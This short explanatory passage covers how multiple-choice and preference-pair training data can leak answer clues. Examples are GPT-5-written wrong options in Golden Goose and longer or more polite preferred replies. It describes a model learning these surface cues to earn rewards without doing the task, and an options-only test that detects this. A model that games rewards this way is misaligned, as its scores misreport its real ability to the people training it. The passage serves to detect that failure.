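Shuffling also doesn't remove clues in the text of the options. In Golden Goose, the right option comes from the original solution and GPT-5 wrote the wrong ones. If their styles differ, the model can learn to recognize GPT-5's writing and ignore the chemistry. In preference pairs, the better reply might usually be the longer or more polite one. Chandak and colleagues' options-only test would detect both problems, because a score well above chance would show that the model could earn rewards without doing the task.
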